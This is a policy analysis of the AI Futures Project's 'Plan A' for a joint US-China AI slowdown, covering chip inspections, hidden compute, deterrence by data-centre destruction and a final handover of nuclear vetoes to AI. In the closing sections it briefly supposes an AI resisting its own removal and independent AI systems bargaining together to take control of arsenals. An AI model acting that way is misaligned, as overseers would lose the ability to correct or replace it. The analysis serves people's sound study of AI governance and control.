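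The scenario assumes that American leaders make only good choices, while other countries behave realistically, cheating when it benefits them. Daniel Kokotajlo explains the plan's principles in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He and his co-authors put the chance that something like it will happen at 5 to 20 percent. Even if it does, he sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

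### From counting chips to guarding missiles

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes its stages in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. In the late 2020s, American leaders fear that AI is getting out of control, but they also fear that China will overtake them if they slow down alone, so they propose a joint slowdown. China accepts because it has similar fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Unlike the Baruch Plan, Plan A would put both sides under controls at the same time.

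The two governments begin with chips, in three steps:

1. They take joint control of new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. Inspectors check that the factories ship only to licensed customers.
2. They locate existing chips. Most are in data centers so large that they are hard to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others.
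3. They move the chips to licensed data centers, where each country's auditors can see what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop.

Companies must also publish their algorithms and training methods, so that outsiders can look for dangers and competitors can catch up, but they keep the trained models secret. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes two reasons for this secrecy from the scenario. At the scenario's default pace, a hidden project that obtained a model at the level of top experts might reach superintelligence in about two months. Terrorists could also use such a model to design biological weapons, which the scenario calls "very offense dominant." The scenario recommends defenses against these weapons, but recommends preventing attacks as the better option.

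In the early 2030s, the two governments let companies train more capable AI, up to a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the governments pause AI development near the level of the best human experts. Companies keep these AI systems in secure data centers designed to prevent escape, and have many of them work on aligning a superintelligence. If the AI systems fail, the pause can continue indefinitely.

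Around 2040, governments that are very confident their AI systems are aligned give those systems the final say over the gravest powers, such as nuclear weapons. The American president and China's leader still make policy. But if one of them tried to stage a coup and launch missiles, the aligned AI controlling the missiles would refuse. According to Astral Codex Ten, these AI systems could then wait until 2100 to build a superintelligence if they needed that long to be sure it was safe.

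### Using the time

The AI Futures Project seriously considers an alternative, a complete halt, which it calls Plan S. Its main objection to a halt is that treaties end. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted about thirty years, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States withdrew.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives one author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. At a constant yearly rate, the chance would be 75 percent within 20 years. Plan A therefore proposes using the slowdown to get research help from more capable AI, not just to wait.

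The same author puts the chance of a "great future" at 95 percent after ten years of a well-executed Plan A, 50 percent after ten years of crude limits on computing power, and 20 percent with no slowdown. The first figure assumes that the agreement lasts. If it has an even chance of collapsing, and a collapse returns the chance of a great future to 20 percent, the overall chance falls to about 58 percent. That is still far better than 20 percent, but a collapse could also leave people worse off than if they had never slowed down.

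### The chips nobody finds

The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate about 98.5 percent of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project calculates that if China hid the other 1.5 percent and used them to train the most dangerous military AI it could, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

In the scenario, China has about 8 percent of the world's AI computing power before the deal, so it matters whose chips are missing. If China hid 1.5 percent of its own chips, it would have hidden only 0.12 percent of the world's computing power. If 1.5 percent of the world's computing power were missing and all of it were Chinese, China would have hidden nearly a fifth of its own. Plan A's median estimate is that a competent Chinese project could divert 0.5 percent of the world's computing power, or about 6 percent of China's share.

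The decade also gets shorter if training gets cheaper, because the same hidden chips accomplish more each year. Suppose a hidden project would need *W* years to train a dangerous AI at today's cost, and that cost steadily halves every *h* years. The time it actually needs is:

T = *h* × log₂(1 + 0.693 × *W* / *h*)

The table shows the results for two hypothetical projects. With the amount of computing required today, the first would take 12 years, and the second, which has a third as many chips, would take 36 years.

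| Cost of training a dangerous AI | Years needed | Years needed with a third as many chips |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 12 | 36 |
| Halves every 10 years | 8.7 | 18 |
| Halves every 4 years | 6.5 | 11 |
| Halves every 2 years | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| Halves every year | 3.2 | 4.7 |

Finding two-thirds of the hidden chips delays the project by 24 years if costs stay the same, but by less than three if costs halve every two years. Finding chips is therefore of limited use unless governments also slow algorithmic progress.

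Plan A is meant to do this by getting most AI progress from more chips rather than better algorithms, because inspectors can guard chips but algorithms can leak. Even so, *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that a hidden project could use 38 percent of all progress if companies published their algorithms. Isolating the researchers and their auditors almost completely would cut this to 7 percent, but the public would learn practically nothing about whether the AI was safe.

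A commenter in the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* expects researchers to discover a method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and he thinks this is the plan's fatal weakness. He would therefore make it a serious crime to spread advanced AI knowledge. Another participant replied that the American and Chinese governments would still learn of the method, and each could secretly use it. A third estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of computing power. If that is right, most discoveries would be little use to a hidden project, but a single exception could defeat controls on chips.

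The plan's authors put the chance that a hidden project succeeds in their scenario at less than 10 percent. One of them puts the risk that such a project overtakes the agreement, or is on course to, at around 20 percent. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about these projects. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that even a failed project would be worthwhile for China because the agreement would slow America down. But China would get that benefit without cheating, so the slowdown is more a reason for China to sign than to hide chips.

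Alexander calls the agreement "trustless," meaning it should work even if each country expects the other to cheat. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each country would still have to trust the first count of chips, the inspectors and their equipment, and the other country not to use inspections for spying. He adds that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give a government a reason to stay in the agreement once its leaders or its relative power change. This is a stronger objection than the risk of hidden chips, since Plan A itself says the agreement is more likely to break down than to lose to a secret project.

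### Building data centers to be destroyed

Chips that companies build during the slowdown would make a later race faster. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway burst of AI progress about five times as fast. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates that a burst that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Anyone who cheated could also use any published algorithms that the two governments had banned as too dangerous.

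Plan A proposes Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States builds its new data centers in Mongolia, close to China, and China builds its own in Canada. If the deal collapses, neither country can easily defend its data centers, so each destroys its own rather than let the other capture them. Each country's chips also stop working unless the other country keeps sending them encrypted messages. Plan A deliberately puts the most powerful computers where attack is much easier than defense, whereas Buterin wants to make important things harder to attack.

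Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the destruction. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which works when neither side attacks, this arrangement works only if a government is willing to attack a cheater's data centers and lose its own in return. To prevent quick rebuilding, the government would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which might by then make up most of the economy.

China would have an especially weak incentive to go through with the destruction. In 2040 the United States has 35 percent of the world's computing power, China 20 percent and other countries 45 percent. After the destruction, they would be left with stored chips, split in the pre-deal proportions of 80, 8 and 12 percent. China's computing power would fall from more than half that of the United States to a tenth. If China discovered American cheating, it might prefer to keep its data centers and race.

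Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval, which would make the threat more believable but could turn a false alarm into an economic disaster. He leans instead toward having governments limit the number of chips first and let software improve slowly. They could add chips later, whereas persuading anyone to destroy valuable existing data centers would be very hard. But better software leaks to hidden projects, so governments would have to choose between a faster race if the deal collapses and more dangerous cheating while it lasts.

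He also worries that Plan A would help China catch up, and that a Chinese victory in a later race could produce a global dictator. He still thinks the plan would reduce the risk of an AI takeover more than it would increase this danger.

### A Security Council for AI

Noah Weinberger, a student of political science, objected to Kokotajlo's comparison of international AI control to the UN Security Council. He pointed out that Russia had used its veto to block action over Ukraine and that the United States had used its veto to protect allies. He thought a binding AI treaty was far off unless the permanent members gave up their vetoes and a veto rotated among countries in the Global South.

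Plan A avoids the Security Council by starting with two countries, the United States and China. Each country regulates its own companies and lets others check, so there is no global regulator. But both countries would still have a veto in practice. Neither could raise the ceiling on AI without the other's consent, which makes the plan safer. The veto also makes enforcement harder, because nobody could outvote either country if it broke the rules. The other could only protest, retaliate or end the agreement.

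Other countries would have much less power than the United States and China. Scott Alexander describes them on Astral Codex Ten as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers." They would follow the rules in exchange for data centers, access to AI and a share of the wealth it produced. Alexander does not think the plan strictly needs them, because they could do little with AI alone. If the two powers later decided to withhold chips from Brazil, for example, Brazil would have nowhere else to buy them. A country that hosted an important chip factory could bargain for better terms, at least until the two powers built factories elsewhere.

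Adding a third major AI power would make the arrangement fairer but also easier to break. Davidson points out that if Europe caught up, some of its data centers would have to be within China's reach and others within America's. The United States could no longer destroy all of Europe's data centers by itself, so it would be unable to respond if China and Europe broke the agreement together.

Ordinary people would face less surveillance than in Bostrom's proposal, because inspectors would monitor machines instead of everyone's behavior. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the rules would mainly cover specialized chips such as Nvidia's H100, which costs about $40,000. Phones and laptops do not contain these chips, and combining hundreds of ordinary chips to replace one would be very inefficient. The rules could stay this narrow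 only as long as dangerous AI requires specialized chips.

The controls would also spread beyond chips and data centers, until the United States and China were supervising much of the world's new industry. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, America's would grow about nine times as much as China's over ten years, and America could overwhelm China. To prevent this, governments would confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all of them could monitor. They would also use the zones to stop people from turning new medical technology into weapons.

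### An AI that can refuse

It is harder to say whether the final stage creates a dominant guardian. An AI that could only block a launch would have much less power than one that could also order one. If misaligned, either AI could disarm its own country, but only the second could start a nuclear war.

Even a simple veto would weaken deterrence if rivals knew that the American AI would never permit a nuclear strike, because they would have less reason to fear retaliation. Either the AI would have to permit retaliation in some circumstances, or every nuclear power would have to hand over its weapons at about the same time.

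People would also have to decide whether they could take the veto back. If a president could cancel it alone, a president planning a coup would do that first. If nobody could cancel it, people would be stuck with it even if the AI's values turned out to be wrong. Requiring several independent institutions to agree would be a compromise, but they would need a way to remove the AI without it being able to stop them.

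There might be more than one such guardian. Alexander expects countries to give their AI systems their own values, or to let companies and individuals do so, and he expects the systems to settle conflicts by bargaining. No single AI would rule if the systems remained independent, but if they reached a lasting bargain and together controlled every major arsenal, people could lose control to the group as completely as to one AI.

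### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about these risks, but they have agreed to very little of Plan A. In September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical statements. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

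These steps could build the habits of communication that Plan A needs. But neither government has announced joint control of chips, inspections of data centers or a ceiling on AI capability. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

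American chip policy is moving away from Plan A. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes a rule that took effect on the day of the summit and requires licenses to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule aims to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centers. Plan A would instead give China a larger share of the world's computing power and put its newest data centers abroad under joint inspection.

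Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent adds that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. That would rule out Davidson's automatic strikes on data centers. It might let an AI veto a launch a person ordered, but not make the final decision to attack.

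Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that politicians would do this even in a crisis. He thinks they would find it simpler to take over the AI companies, which voters already dislike. That could leave one government with the concentrated power that Plan A is supposed to prevent.

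### The power each stage calls for

Plan A needs a different level of power at each stage.

| Stage | Who holds the power | Level of power |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and inspecting chips | The United States and China | Control of one chokepoint, shared by two powers that can resist each other |
| Raising the ceiling on AI | The same two governments, with other countries as observers | The same chokepoint, extended to robots and factories |
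| Pausing near the level of top experts | The same governments, which also supervise the AI systems | Joint control that other countries could hardly resist |
| Giving AI the final say over the gravest powers | AI systems, while people make policy | Parity if the systems are independent and people can replace them; decisive advantage if they act together and nobody can |

At first, neither government needs to be able to defeat the other, and either can leave. But together they could probably overpower any country that tried to build a superintelligence without them. By the third stage, their joint power could give them a decisive advantage over everyone else, limited mainly by their distrust of each other. The handover in 2040 would protect people from a leader who tried to abuse that power, but only by giving AI systems enough power to stop such a leader.
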